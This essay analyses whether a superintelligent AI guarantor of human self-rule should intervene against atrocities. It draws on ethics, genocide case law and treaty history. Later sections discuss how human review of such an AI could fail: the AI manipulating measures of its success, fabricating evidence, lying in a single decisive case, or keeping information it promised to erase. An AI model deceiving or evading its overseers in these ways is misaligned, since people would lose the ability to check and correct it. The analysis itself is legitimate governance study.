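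Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the model's fastest run took five hours and eighteen minutes and cost about $50 in computing. But AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*.

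Such abilities can also spread quickly. In 2025 AISI found that models anyone could download were six to ten months behind the best models at cyber tasks, and it later measured smaller gaps. AISI warns that these measurements do not predict whether downloadable models will match the latest advances. If they do, many more people will be able to carry out attacks that recently required experts, which is how a type 1 vulnerability develops.

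Defenders have made progress too. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) says that ordinary defences against cyberattacks are no longer sufficient. Anthropic worked with the company Theorem to have Claude write machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Unlike ordinary testing, which can find some bugs, a proof can show that a whole class of bugs is absent. Such proofs used to take experts years.

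The proofs cover only specified parts of the libraries, though, along with inputs smaller than 64 megabytes and a model of one computing environment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They don't protect against stolen passwords or flaws in the many other programs on a company network.

Attackers therefore seem to have the advantage for now, since an AI can break into a whole network while defenders have proved properties of only some of its parts. But defenders may do better in the long run. They can repair the software, copy the repaired version to every computer with little effort, and rely on the proof for as long as the code doesn't change and the proof's assumptions hold. A guarantor could give a domain secure software without watching its residents.

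### Why biology may be different

Fixing a weakness in the human body takes longer than fixing one in software. Factories have to make a vaccine, health workers have to give it to each person, and some people will refuse it, while a germ copies itself. Biologists also lack the complete description of the immune system that they would need to prove people are safe.

Nielsen adds that biological danger depends on accidents of history as well as the laws of physics. Whether a pathogen can cause a pandemic depends partly on how well people's immune systems can already make antibodies to it. A domain that had kept outsiders away for several generations might have little immunity to diseases its neighbours considered mild.

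Some of the differences make biological attacks harder. An AI can rehearse a cyberattack repeatedly on a simulated network, but a biological attacker has to produce a real germ and can't easily test it on people. Good air filters and masks can also protect people from a germ that nobody has identified.

In case C, a guarantor could start by offering filters, vaccines and help in detecting outbreaks. With the domain's agreement, it could also watch orders for synthetic DNA and put tripwire monitors in laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Most residents would hardly notice. But these measures would not be enough if five people with household equipment could make a germ that kills billions. If the guarantor couldn't stop such a germ from spreading, it would have to choose between watching people in their homes and leaving a few residents able to kill billions.

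## Is a guarantor that stands by complicit?

A guarantor that accepts any limit on its actions will probably one day know of a terrible harm that it could prevent but has promised not to. In Case A, the clearest example, soldiers are killing a minority. The guarantor could disarm them almost at once without hurting anyone, but it keeps its promise. Many people would say it shares the blame for the deaths.

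Critics who call the guarantor complicit could mean that it failed to rescue people, that it contributed to the killing, or that it upholds the arrangements that made the killing possible. These charges call for different remedies. If its only fault is failing to rescue anyone, it has to interfere to correct that. If it is supplying the army with fuel, it can stop, perhaps without breaking its promise.

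### Killing and letting die

According to the *doctrine of doing and allowing*, doing harm needs a stronger justification than allowing an equal harm. The philosopher Philippa Foot illustrated this with a driver hurrying to save five people from the tide. The driver may pass someone else who needs rescuing, because the five would die if the driver stopped. But if someone lies trapped on the only road, the driver may not run that person over to reach the five, even though the choice is again between one life and five.

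If the doctrine is right, the guarantor's conduct is less bad than the soldiers'. That alone doesn't make it acceptable, since Foot's driver also had an excellent reason for not stopping. In 1975 James Rachels described a bystander with no such reason. Smith drowns his six-year-old cousin in the bath for an inheritance. Jones plans to do the same to his own cousin, but the boy slips, hits his head and drowns while Jones watches. Rachels thought Jones was no better than Smith. Defenders of the doctrine can answer that Jones's motive is so vile that it hides the difference between killing and letting die. A guarantor that stands by to keep a promise has a much better motive than Jones, though it could save the victims just as easily.

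Singer argues that we ought to prevent harm when we can do so with little sacrifice, which also supports a welfare-maximising guardian. In his example, you walk past a shallow pond and see a child drowning. You ought to wade in, even though you will muddy your clothes. Singer thinks this is true no matter how many other people could help, and in case A perhaps nobody else can.

The absolutist's best answer is that a rescue would make the guarantor give up something important, its promise. But nearly everyone who had promised the pond's owners to stay off their land would still wade in and apologise afterwards. The guarantor's promise matters far more, because it protects the self-rule of ten million people. Even so, under Singer's principle the guarantor must weigh the minority's lives against the damage this one rescue would do to self-rule, which may be much less than the whole value of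 self-rule.

The guarantor also has a closer relationship to the residents than a passer-by does. In most English-speaking countries, the law doesn't require a stranger to save a drowning child, but it does require a lifeguard to try, because the lifeguard took the job and swimmers rely on that. If the guarantor promised to protect the residents as well as their government, it is in the lifeguard's position. The minority may have a similar claim even if the promise was vague, especially if they gave up their weapons because they thought the guarantor would keep them safe.

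### What makes someone an accomplice

A bystander can do something gravely wrong without being an accomplice. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argues that people are accountable for a wrong when they intentionally take part in it, even if their own part made no difference. His best-known example is the bombing of Dresden in 1945, for which he holds each bomber crew accountable even though the city would have burned without that crew. A guarantor that only watches the soldiers isn't taking part in what they do.

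Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), base complicity on causal contribution instead. They argue that an accomplice voluntarily does something that contributes to another person's wrong, and knows or ought to know that it does. Someone who hates the crime can still be an accomplice, though accomplices who share its purpose are more to blame. Lepora and Goodin discuss the refugee camps in Zaire, where leaders of the Rwandan genocide took control of much of the aid. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières left in late 1994 because it didn't want to go on supporting the killers. Other agencies stayed because the refugees needed them.

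A guarantor that supplies the domain could face the same choice. Suppose the army uses the guarantor's satellite navigation to find the minority's villages. Once the guarantor knows this, it contributes to the killing by leaving the service on. It can switch the service off without entering the domain, but it should try to cut off only the army's access, because hospitals and ambulances may depend on the same systems.

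The promise itself might also contribute to the crime. A watchman who tells burglars that he will be asleep at midnight has helped them, even if he never touches the door. An unconditional guarantee assures a murderous government that nobody will stop it. The guarantor may have known of no planned crime when it made the promise, but it can't plead ignorance if it repeats the assurance during a massacre. It could refuse to tell the government what it will do, but then residents wouldn't know whether they could rely on the promise either.

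### Serbia's responsibility for Srebrenica

The International Court of Justice (2007) had to separate these charges in a case about the Srebrenica massacre. Bosnia and Herzegovina wanted the Court to hold Serbia responsible, because Serbia had close military, political and financial links with the Bosnian Serb forces that carried out the killings. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007) records how the judges voted:

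| Charge against Serbia | Finding | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Committing genocide | Not responsible | 13–2 |
| Complicity in genocide | Not responsible | 11–4 |
| Failing to prevent genocide | Responsible | 12–3 |

The Court held that an accomplice must actively help the killers while knowing that genocide is under way or about to begin. It found no conclusive proof that Serbia's leaders knew of the decision to kill the men of Srebrenica when Bosnian Serb commanders made it. Judges Keith and Bennouna would have found Serbia complicit.

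A state can breach its duty to prevent genocide by doing nothing. The duty begins when the state learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk. The state must then use "all means reasonably available" to it, but it doesn't have to succeed. How much it must do depends mainly on its "capacity to influence effectively" the people involved, which varies with its distance from them and the strength of its links to them. Serbia had more influence over the Bosnian Serbs than any other state, and the Court found that it had done nothing.

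The Court held that Serbia could not excuse itself by arguing that its efforts would have failed, since several states acting together might have succeeded. But it awarded Bosnia no money for this breach, because nobody had proved that Serbia could have averted the massacre.

If the duty grows with capacity, a superintelligent guarantor would have about as strong a duty as anyone could. Distance hardly matters to it, and it would probably learn of the danger before any government did. Even if Serbia had tried to stop the massacre, it might have failed, and that doubt spared it from paying compensation. But if the guarantor's efforts are practically certain to work, a massacre that goes ahead shows that it didn't try, and there would be little doubt that trying would have prevented the killing.

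The Court added that every state may act only within the limits of international law, so the duty to prevent genocide doesn't give states a general licence to invade. An absolutist could argue that the non-interference guarantee is the law between the guarantor and the domain, so a forcible rescue is not "reasonably available". This is a fair argument, but the guarantor would still have to use every means the promise allows, such as warning the government, cutting off military supplies and sheltering refugees. The promise might also be void. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule that states can't contract out of, and the prohibition of genocide is a standard example. A court might still uphold a promise to stand aside, because it doesn't order anyone to kill, but drafters couldn't be sure that it would.

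Two of the judges who voted against the finding on prevention thought the majority had made the duty too broad. Judge Tomka would have extended it abroad only where a state exercises jurisdiction or controls the people concerned. Judge Skotnikov called the majority's version "politically appealing" but "hardly measurable" in legal terms. He thought a state has the duty only in territory under its jurisdiction or control, but must succeed there. Under his test, a guarantor's duty would depend on whether it controls a domain that it could take over in an hour but has promised to leave alone. If it does, it would be responsible for every genocide there; otherwise, it would have no duty at all. The majority's sliding scale seems to suit a guarantor better.

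### Later cases

*Bystanders No More*, a law journal article, examines how courts have extended the duty to prevent genocide beyond a state's own borders. In 2024 Nicaragua sued Germany at the International Court of Justice over its support for Israel during the war in Gaza, alleging that Germany was facilitating genocide and had failed to do everything possible to prevent it. The court refused to order emergency measures that April but let the case continue.

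In *The Gambia v. Myanmar*, decided on 19 November 2026, the International Court of Justice ruled on the Myanmar army's 2017 attacks on the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, the Court accepted that the attacks killed at least 10,000 people, and more than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh. The judges held by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. Trapp (2026) points out in *The Court Has Now Opened the Door* that this was the first time the Court had held a state directly responsible for committing genocide. By the same margin, the judges held that Myanmar had failed to prevent genocide, because it did nothing to restrain civilians who joined its forces' attacks.

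Myanmar is more like the government in case A than the guarantor, since its own army did much of the killing. The finding therefore doesn't settle how much a powerful outsider must do. But the dissent confirms how hard it is to prove genocidal intent, since judges still disagree about it nine years later. The six dissenting judges had no doubt that Myanmar's forces committed serious abuses, but thought the aim could reasonably have been forced displacement or collective punishment rather than genocide.

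The case also shows what an outsider can do without force. IIMM's *ICJ*, a page by the UN's investigators for Myanmar, explains that the Court let The Gambia sue because every party to the Genocide Convention has a common interest in preventing genocide. A guarantor could collect evidence and bring a case before a human court. That would do little for people about to die, though it might deter the next government.

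In 2007 the Court held that a state breaches the duty only if genocide follows, so a state that ignores a serious risk can't be held responsible if it gets lucky. Two weeks after the Myanmar judgment, Pavlopoulos (2026) described the Court as recognising that a state may breach the duty when there is a serious risk (*The Obligation to Prevent Genocide*). This standard fits moral blame better, because a reckless bystander deserves no credit for good luck. But it could also give a guarantor a reason to intervene based on its own forecasts.

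### Keeping the rescuers out

Suppose that a neighbouring domain sends an army to save the minority in case A. The guarantor turns the army back because it has promised to protect the domain from invasion, and the killing continues. The guarantor has now prevented a rescue as well as failing to carry one out. Matthew Hanser argued in 1999 that the division between killing and letting die is too simple, and that philosophers need another category for preventing people from being saved. Someone who holds you back from the pond while the child drowns seems much closer to a killer than to a passer-by. On Lepora and Goodin's account, the guarantor has knowingly contributed to the killing, perhaps decisively.

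This is a serious problem for the absolutist, whose guarantor only defends the border. The guarantor makes the killers safer by keeping its promises to defend the border and not to interfere inside it.

In September 1991 the UN Security Council imposed an arms embargo on the whole of Yugoslavia. The Bosnian Serbs took over weapons from the Yugoslav army, but the Bosnian government had few of its own and couldn't legally import more. In 1993 Elihu Lauterpacht, the judge Bosnia had appointed for its case at the International Court of Justice, suggested that the embargo was making UN members unknowing and unwilling supporters of genocide. A guarantor that enforced a technology ceiling could likewise leave a minority defenceless if the ceiling banned the weapons it needed but let the government keep its rifles. It could also trap that minority if it defended the borders of neighbours that refused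 to admit refugees.

The guarantor could let the rescuers through. But any neighbour that wanted the territory would claim to be a rescuer, and the guarantor would have to decide which claims were sincere. It could instead keep every army out and stop the massacre itself. This seems better, because a guarantor that prevents everyone else from helping has taken on their responsibility. An absolutist who rejects both options could have the guarantor stop protecting the border until the killing ends. That would keep the promise not to interfere, but it might well start a war.

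Even if no one ever attempts a rescue, the guarantor may be upholding an arrangement that encourages atrocities. Thomas Pogge similarly argues in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002) that rich countries not only fail to help the poor but also impose global rules that foreseeably and avoidably keep people poor. Under these rules, for example, anyone who seizes power in a country can sell its oil and borrow money in its name, which makes coups more attractive. A guarantee that covers whoever controls the capital encourages coups in the same way, because a general who overthrows an elected government gains the guarantor's protection.

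Critics such as Mathias Risse reply that poverty has fallen enormously under the present global order, so it isn't clear that the order harms the poor. Whether it does depends on what we compare it with. Similarly, the domain in case A may have enjoyed centuries of peace that it would not have had without a guarantor. But Pogge compares institutions with feasible alternatives. If the drafters could have included an exception for massacres that would have saved most of the minority without causing worse harm elsewhere, the minority has a strong complaint against them. It has the same complaint against the guarantor if the guarantor helped choose the terms or could have sought to change them.

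### The guarantor's defence

The guarantor's most direct defence is that it gave its word. Joseph Raz's account of promises helps explain how this could bind it even when breaking its word would do more good. Raz thinks a promise gives you a reason to keep it and also a reason to disregard some of the reasons for breaking it. If you have promised to help a friend move house, you shouldn't consider whether you would rather see a film. But the promise doesn't require you to ignore an injured child on the way. Similarly, the non-interference guarantee could require the guarantor to disregard ordinary gains in welfare, such as better schools, without requiring it to disregard a massacre.

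The parties could state that the promise covers massacres, but most philosophers think a promise to do something seriously wrong doesn't bind, however clear its wording. The parties disagree about whether standing by is seriously wrong, so neither side can settle the argument by pointing to the text.

If the guarantor's makers built it so that it couldn't break its promise, it would make little sense to blame the guarantor for standing by. The responsibility would fall on the makers, just as a driver who removed the brakes last week is to blame if the car won't stop today. The makers would need to have had a very good reason for removing the guarantor's ability to intervene.

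Another defence is that the victims' own community chose these terms. This has little force if a hostile majority outvoted the minority. It is stronger if the minority also voted for an absolute promise because it feared a guarantor free to decide when to intervene more than it feared its neighbours. Similarly, if a mountaineer tells companions not to risk a rescue, they do nothing wrong by respecting that wish. But if the mountaineer later calls for help and they can give it safely, the earlier instruction doesn't excuse them for refusing. The minority in case A is calling for help, and its children never agreed to the promise.

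The absolutist can also say that constant rescue would leave the residents with no real responsibility for one another. This is a good argument against preventing every accident and foolish vote, but a weaker one against stopping one massacre in a thousand years, because the residents would still govern themselves in everything else. Even if the prospect of rescue made them less careful to restrain their generals, refusing to rescue the minority for that reason would mean letting them die to keep everyone else vigilant.

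### The problem of evil

Theologians and philosophers have long argued about a similar case. The *problem of evil* is the difficulty of explaining why a God who is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good would allow terrible things. In 1955 J. L. Mackie argued that such a God and any evil cannot logically both exist.

The usual reply is the *free-will defence*, which says that God gave people freedom because it is valuable, and that people who are free to do good are also free to do evil. Mackie objected that God could have created people who would always freely choose good. In *God, Freedom, and Evil* (1974), Alvin Plantinga answered that even God can't determine what people freely do. Perhaps everyone God could have created would have done at least one wrong thing if left free. In that case, God could not have created a world that had the good free people do but no evil.

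Many philosophers think Plantinga's defense defeats the charge of inconsistency, since he needs only to show that his story is possible. The defense helps a guarantor much less, because a guarantor has to explain why it doesn't stop residents who have decided to kill. It didn't create the residents, so it doesn't have to explain why they are capable of murder.

Steven Boër argued against the free-will defence in 1978 that God could let people choose freely and prevent only the harm, for instance by making a gun jam. In case A the guarantor could likewise let the soldiers decide to shoot and then disable their rifles. Defenders reply that if guns always jammed, people would realise they couldn't shoot anyone, and choosing not to shoot would lose its meaning. Richard Swinburne argues that people have serious responsibility for one another only if they can do one another serious harm, so God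 would reduce their responsibility by preventing the worst harm.

This seems right about a world in which nobody can ever get hurt. But people don't need to be able to kill 500,000 others to have serious responsibility. A parent who can neglect a child already has plenty of responsibility. The victims' freedom matters too, and a massacre takes all of it away.

Peter van Inwagen, in *The Problem of Evil* (2006), offers a subtler defence. Suppose God has a good purpose that requires allowing some horrors, but no exact number of them. God could always have prevented one more without defeating that purpose, but could not have prevented them all, so God must draw an arbitrary line. A victim on the wrong side can't complain merely that the line was arbitrary. A guarantor with a numerical threshold for atrocities could use the same reasoning. If it intervenes at 1,000 organised killings a year,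 it can defend staying out at 990, even though ten more deaths would have made no difference to self-rule. This reasoning defends having a threshold, but it doesn't excuse setting one so high that the guarantor ignores case A.

The case for standing by is weaker when nobody chose the harm. In 1979 William Rowe described a fawn that is badly burned in a forest fire and lies in agony for days before it dies. No one's free choice caused the fire, so God could have put it out without taking away anyone's freedom. Similarly, respect for self-rule gives a guarantor little reason to withhold help after an earthquake if the residents want it.

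Some theists reply to Rowe that human minds are too limited for us to expect to see God's reasons. A superintelligence could say the same about its own reasons, and it might be right. But residents would be unwise to accept this as an excuse, because a guarantor that didn't care about them could say it too. They need reasons for its restraint that they can check, preferably ones it gave before the killing began.

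The guarantor has one defence that God lacks, because it might be mistaken. If it can't tell whether soldiers are starting a massacre or fighting a rebellion, it has a good reason to hesitate. That reason weakens as the evidence accumulates, and in case A there is hardly any doubt left. But the guarantor can't compensate people it has allowed to die, as many theists believe God can.

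## Does an exception clause destroy the self-rule it qualifies?

An exception clause would let the guarantor stop a massacre without breaking its word. Some residents might still reject the clause, on the grounds that they would no longer govern themselves even if the guarantor never used it. They could argue as follows:

1. Somebody has to decide whether an exception applies.
2. If the guarantor decides, no human can overrule it.
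3. The guarantor can therefore block or reverse anything the domain does by declaring an exception.
4. The domain's laws then stand only because the guarantor allows them to, and people who live by someone else's permission do not govern themselves.

The German jurist Carl Schmitt made a similar argument about states. *Political Theology* (1922) begins with the claim that the sovereign is whoever decides on the exception. Schmitt thought that no constitution could describe every emergency in advance, so somebody must decide whether there is an emergency and how to respond. Whoever does so holds the highest authority, whatever powers the constitution gives parliaments and courts. On this view, the guarantor would be sovereign and the domain's parliament would be like a town council. Schmitt later joined the Nazi Party, but people with very different politics accept his point about emergencies.

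The critics' argument against exceptions applies to absolute promises too. A guarantor far stronger than the domain can enter it with or without an exception clause, so if living at the guarantor's mercy is enough to end self-rule, an absolute promise doesn't preserve self-rule either. But residents under an absolute promise know that any intervention is a breach. An exception clause lets the guarantor call an intervention lawful, and other domains may believe that claim.

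The last step also treats self-rule as all or nothing. The British Parliament could legally abolish the Scottish Parliament, and in 2023 the British government used its power to block a Scottish bill for the first time, over gender recognition. Scots still run their own schools, hospitals and courts, and few would call this worthless. But they also elect members of the British Parliament, whereas the residents of the domain would have no vote in the guarantor's decisions.

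How much self-rule is left depends on what the clause covers and who interprets it. Stronger powers have attached such conditions or exceptions to their protection of Awadh, Cuba and Cyprus.

### Awadh and the duty to govern well

In 1801 the ruler of Awadh, which Mill called Oude, gave the East India Company about half his territory to pay for the British troops that would defend the kingdom. He kept the rest under a treaty that required his own officers to run an administration "conducive to the prosperity of his subjects".

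The treaty did not state what would happen if he governed badly. Lord Wellesley, the Governor-General who imposed it, expected him to fail and thought the Company would end up running the whole kingdom. In 1834 the Company's directors admitted that British protection had helped to cause the misrule, as Mill later argued.

British officials once negotiated a more exact clause, in a treaty dated 11 September 1837 (Qatar Digital Library, *Treaty between the East India Company and the King of Oudh*). If serious misrule continued, the Company could put its own officers in charge of any part of the kingdom, but it had to account for every rupee and pay the surplus to the king's treasury. The Company's superiors in London cancelled the whole treaty, partly because it made the king pay for troops the Company already owed him. The Governor-General then told the king only that he no longer had to pay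 for them. In the 1850s the Company's representative in Awadh still thought the treaty was valid.

By 1855 senior British officials agreed that the king's failures had ended the treaty of 1801 and differed mainly over the remedy. William Sleeman, who had toured Awadh and found landowners plundering and murdering with impunity, wanted the Company to take over the administration but spend all the revenue on the kingdom and its royal family. Lord Dalhousie, the Governor-General, decided to take the surplus too. In February 1856 the king refused to sign away his powers, saying that treaties were for equals, and the Company annexed the kingdom. In 1857 Awadh became a centre of the rebellion against British rule.

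The misrule was real, and Sleeman reported that most people in Awadh wanted British government. But because the treaty imposed a duty without specifying a remedy for breaching it, the stronger party could choose the remedy that benefited it most.

### Cuba and "adequate" government

When the United States went to war with Spain in 1898, Congress promised to leave the government of Cuba to its people. It later added conditions, which appear in the treaty reproduced in the National Archives' *Platt Amendment (1903)*. Cuba agreed that the United States could intervene to keep the island independent, or to ensure its government was "adequate for the protection of life, property, and individual liberty". Cuba also accepted limits on its debts and treaties, and promised to sell or lease land for American naval bases. According to *Milestones*, a US State Department history, Cuba had to agree before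 American forces would withdraw. Its constitutional convention resisted at first, then accepted the conditions by 16 votes to 11.

Elihu Root, the Secretary of War who drafted the clause, interpreted it narrowly. *A Caribbean Policy for the United States*, a 1914 law journal editorial, quotes his assurance that intervention was not "synonymous with intermeddling" and needed "just and substantial grounds". The treaty did not oblige later American governments to share this reading.

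The clause was first used in 1906, after a request from Cuba's president, Tomás Estrada Palma. Rebels had risen against him after a disputed election. Through the American consul general, he secretly asked for two warships and said he would later ask for intervention (Steinhart, 1906, *Telegram from Frank Maximilian Steinhart to William Loeb*). Six days later, Theodore Roosevelt noted that Estrada Palma intended to resign and that his vice-president and cabinet seemed unwilling to take over (U.S. State Department, 1906, *The President to Acting Secretary of State Bacon*). Cuba would then have no government, let alone an adequate one. A losing faction could thus bring in the guarantor by giving up office.

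Paul Charlton, the War Department's lawyer, advised in *Memorandum from Paul Charlton to William H. Taft* that the American president could decide to intervene in Cuba. Americans governed the country until 1909.

The editorial of 1914 treated their departure as proof that the clause did not endanger independence, and recommended similar terms for other republics around the Caribbean. But the National Archives lists further interventions in 1912, 1917 and 1920. The threat of landing troops could also be enough. In 1922 the American envoy Enoch Crowder pressed President Alfredo Zayas into replacing much of the cabinet. A clause about adequate government can apply to nearly any government decision, because bad budgets and corrupt ministers also make a government less adequate.

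The two countries ended the arrangement in 1934, although the United States kept its base at Guantánamo Bay. The University of Pittsburgh Press, describing a book by the historian Louis Pérez, calls the Platt Amendment the principal instrument of American expansion in Cuba. The amendment badly damaged Cuba's self-rule but did not destroy it. Cuba remained a state, held elections and eventually got rid of the clause, none of which Awadh could do.

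### Cyprus and the right to "take action"

Cyprus became independent in 1960 under a constitution that divided power between its Greek and Turkish communities. In the *Treaty of Guarantee* (1960), Greece, Turkey and Britain guaranteed the island's independence and this constitutional order. Article II also committed them to prohibit activity that promoted partition or union with another country. If someone broke the treaty, Article IV required the three to consult. If they couldn't act together, each could "take action" alone, provided its "sole aim" was to restore the order the treaty had set up.

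The Cyprus clause looks safer than the Cuban one because it has three guarantors, a duty to consult and a stated purpose. But it doesn't define "action", set a time limit or name anyone to settle disputes. Koumoullis writes in *How Cyprus paid the price of vague wording* that its vagueness should surprise any thinking person. The Cyprus Mail's *A layman's guide to the Treaty of Guarantee* argues that the UN Charter narrowed the clause, because a treaty registered with the UN can't authorise force that the Charter forbids.

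The guarantors did not restore the constitution when power-sharing collapsed amid communal violence in 1963. In July 1974 Greece's military government backed a coup against the Cypriot president, so one of the guarantors had broken the guarantee. Turkey consulted Britain, which declined to join it in military action. Turkey then invaded. According to Kareklas's *International Law on the Turkish Military Intervention of Cyprus*, Article IV is the strongest basis for Turkey's case, and Turkey initially said it was acting to guarantee the island's independence.

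The leader installed by the coup resigned three days after the landing, and the constitutional successor took over as acting president. If Turkey had then withdrawn, Article IV might now have a fairly good reputation. But after peace talks failed in August, Turkish troops advanced again until they held more than a third of the island. Well over 100,000 Greek Cypriots fled south. The island has been divided ever since, although the treaty was meant to prevent partition.

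Turkey's defenders reply that the 1960 order had already failed Turkish Cypriots, and Fair Observer reports that most Turkish Cypriots want the troops to stay for their security. That is a serious reason to protect them, but protecting them is a different aim from restoring the 1960 order. The treaty gave nobody the authority to rule that Turkey was pursuing a different aim and make it leave.

In all three cases the intervener gained revenue, bases or strategic territory. A superintelligence might want none of these, but it could still interpret its powers too broadly, because it would probably be confident in its own judgement, often with good reason.

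### Who judges the judge?

A *self-judging* clause lets the party that invokes it decide whether its conditions hold. States like such clauses. Pavel (2021), in *The Rule of Law and the Limits of Anarchy*, points out that governments often accept a rule but refuse to let a court apply it. In the Genocide Convention, for example, they have entered the most reservations against the provision that gives the International Court of Justice jurisdiction. Pavel warns that a state acting on its own judgement of someone else's breach may have the facts wrong or favour itself. Others may also reject its verdict even when it is right.

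In *Russia: Traffic in Transit* (2019), a World Trade Organization panel had to decide how far such a clause reaches. Ukraine had complained that Russia was restricting Ukrainian goods crossing Russia to Central Asia. Russia relied on an exception in the main trade treaty, which lets a country take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests during a war or other emergency in international relations. Russia argued that these words left the matter entirely to Russia, so the panel had no power to review it.

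The panel disagreed. It held that a country may largely judge for itself what its security requires, but that outsiders can determine whether there is a war or emergency, because that is a question of fact. It also required good faith, including at least a plausible connection between the restrictions and the emergency. Russia still won, because there was plainly an emergency in its relations with Ukraine and the restrictions were plausibly connected to it.

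A guarantor's clause could divide the question in the same way. Humans might judge whether soldiers were killing people, while the guarantor judged how best to stop them.

But the WTO also shows that a ruling can't make a powerful party comply, though it may still make the violation public. In 2022 another panel rejected the American claim that tariffs on steel and aluminium fell under the same exception. The United States refused to remove the tariffs in response. It appealed to a body that could not hear the case because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges.

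### Reviewing something much cleverer than the reviewers

The WTO's panellists could assess Russia's case because they understood wars and trade about as well as Russian officials did. Rost calls this rough similarity in mental ability between rulers and ruled *cognitive comparability*, and argues that theories of good government have always assumed it.

Rost distinguishes two reasons why people might not understand a superintelligence's decision. Its reasoning may be *opaque* because nobody has the tools to look inside it, a problem that better research could solve. Or it may be *incomprehensible* because it involves steps no human mind could follow even with complete access. A guarantor that used only reasoning humans could follow would avoid the second problem but lose much of the advantage of being superintelligent.

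Several checks may then fail together. A central bank can keep its reasoning secret and still answer to a legislature, which can also replace its governor. Suppose that each of three such checks misses one abuse in ten. If they fail independently, all three miss only one abuse in a thousand. But if they all fail whenever humans don't understand the guarantor, all three may miss the same one abuse in ten, and adding a fourth check of the same kind would hardly help.

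People could judge a guarantor by its results instead of its reasoning, as patients judge doctors. Rost thinks this is the most promising route, but it has difficulties. After the guarantor intervenes, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. If it acts to stop a massacre that it says would have begun on Thursday, and no massacre happens, people can't tell whether it prevented one or was wrong about the threat. The guarantor may also understand the measures of its success well enough to influence them.

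Review can therefore work best where reviewers don't have to follow the guarantor's reasoning. In case A, humans can visit the villages, count the dead and question survivors. They need to do this themselves, since a superintelligence could presumably fabricate convincing video. In case B, the guarantor may be the only one able to tell whether a half-trained AI would eventually defeat it, so reviewers would do better to check whether the laboratory had more chips than the agreement allowed.

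### Triggers and consent

A list of triggers is the simplest way to narrow a clause. "A thousand organised killings" leaves less room for interpretation than "adequate government", and residents can see in advance which of their decisions are safe. But a list will leave something out. One reader of *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* doubts that anyone can describe international politics in simple rules without loopholes, and asks whether Chinese police officers sent to make arrests in Taiwan would count as an invasion. A drafter has to choose between missing some disasters and including a general phrase that could cover almost anything. If nobody can overrule the guarantor, missing some disasters is usually the smaller risk, provided that people can add to the list later.

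The guarantor might also help cause the event that triggers the exception, as Britain did in Awadh and Greece did in Cyprus. The clause can't simply forbid the guarantor to act in such cases, because the victims would still need help. It could instead forbid the guarantor to gain any lasting power by intervening.

Requiring *human consent to each use* leaves the final decision to humans instead of the superintelligence, which directly answers Schmitt's argument. The US Constitution similarly requires the federal government to protect a state against domestic violence when the state's legislature asks, or when its executive asks if the legislature can't meet. But consent is useful only if people know who may give it. In the 1840s two rival governments claimed to rule Rhode Island, and the Supreme Court left Congress and the president to decide between them. In Cuba, the president who asked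 for help was a party to the conflict.

In case A, the government would refuse consent. The clause could instead let any one of several bodies consent, such as the parliament, the highest court and an elected council for each minority. With five such bodies, the killers would have to control all of them to block a rescue. But if each body independently had a 1 per cent chance a year of wrongly inviting the guarantor in, the chance that at least one did so in any year would be nearly 5 per cent. That risk seems worth taking if an invitation allows only a short and limited intervention. Consent from inside the domain is the wrong test for case B, because the neighbours are in danger too.

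### A separate adjudicator

The clause could leave doubtful cases to a separate adjudicator. If the guarantor only predicts what an agreed panel would decide, as in one of Neyman's procedures, residents could test its predictions. Suppose a real panel decides 100 cases, chosen at random after the guarantor has recorded its predictions. If more than 3 per cent of its predictions were wrong, the test would have at least a 95 per cent chance of catching an error. This helps with ordinary disputes but offers little protection against a guarantor that predicts honestly for a century and then lies once, in the most important case.

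Neyman also suggests a bargain that gives stronger parties more weight. This may reassure the United States and China, but it is a poor rule for a protected domain, because ten million people would have little weight in it and the minority in case A would have almost none.

Some readers doubted that the adjudicator could be impartial. One observed that powerful parties have rarely deferred to impartial judges, even though they could have found people with little stake in the outcome, and was unsure that even a perfectly aligned AI would do better than an impartial human. Another thought that a system trained to keep the peace would probably acquire many other values too, so nobody could trust it to be politically neutral. Research on current models offers some support for this second objection, because training on one narrow kind of behaviour can change how a model behaves elsewhere.

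A human adjudicator has the opposite weakness, because it can rule against the guarantor but can't enforce the ruling. Rost describes a weak form of review in the European Union, where national parliaments can object that a proposed law belongs at a lower level of government. In 2012 twelve of them objected to a proposal, and the European Commission withdrew it. But the Commission was free to keep the proposal, and said it withdrew it because the governments didn't support it. An objection of this kind mainly makes it politically harder to go ahead.

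A superintelligence might not care about that consequence, but something else might restrain it. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* argues that even a selfish one might hold back if people could move to a rival's territory, or if it had a long-term stake in what they produced. If neither were true, people could refuse to produce more than they needed to survive until it paid in advance. These pressures work only if the superintelligence wants something that humans make. One of Neyman's readers proposed several night-watchmen with separate territories, so that people could choose between them. This would give residents some leverage, at least if the night-watchmen did not agree to return everyone who left.

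### Limits on means and time

What a guarantor has done is often easier to judge than why. A clause can therefore limit the means it may use, for example by letting it disarm soldiers and open a border but not make laws, appoint ministers or collect taxes. Sleeman's advice about Awadh also suggests that the guarantor must not profit from intervening. For a superintelligence, this rule would have to cover information and influence as well as money, so it should leave behind no new sensors and no official who owes it a favour.

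One of Neyman's readers pointed out that an AI investigator has an advantage here over a human one, because people could erase everything it learned except its report on the matter it was sent to examine. Another replied that nobody should believe a promise of erasure without proof, because it is tempting to use a power to search for purposes other than the intended one. The promise would be more convincing if humans held the only copy of the records, though they could hardly check what a superintelligence remembered.

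Strict limits will sometimes lead to deaths. If the guarantor may disarm soldiers but not run a hospital, some of the wounded it could have saved will die. The drafters could allow it to give any help that a resident asks for and can refuse, since such help does not override anyone.

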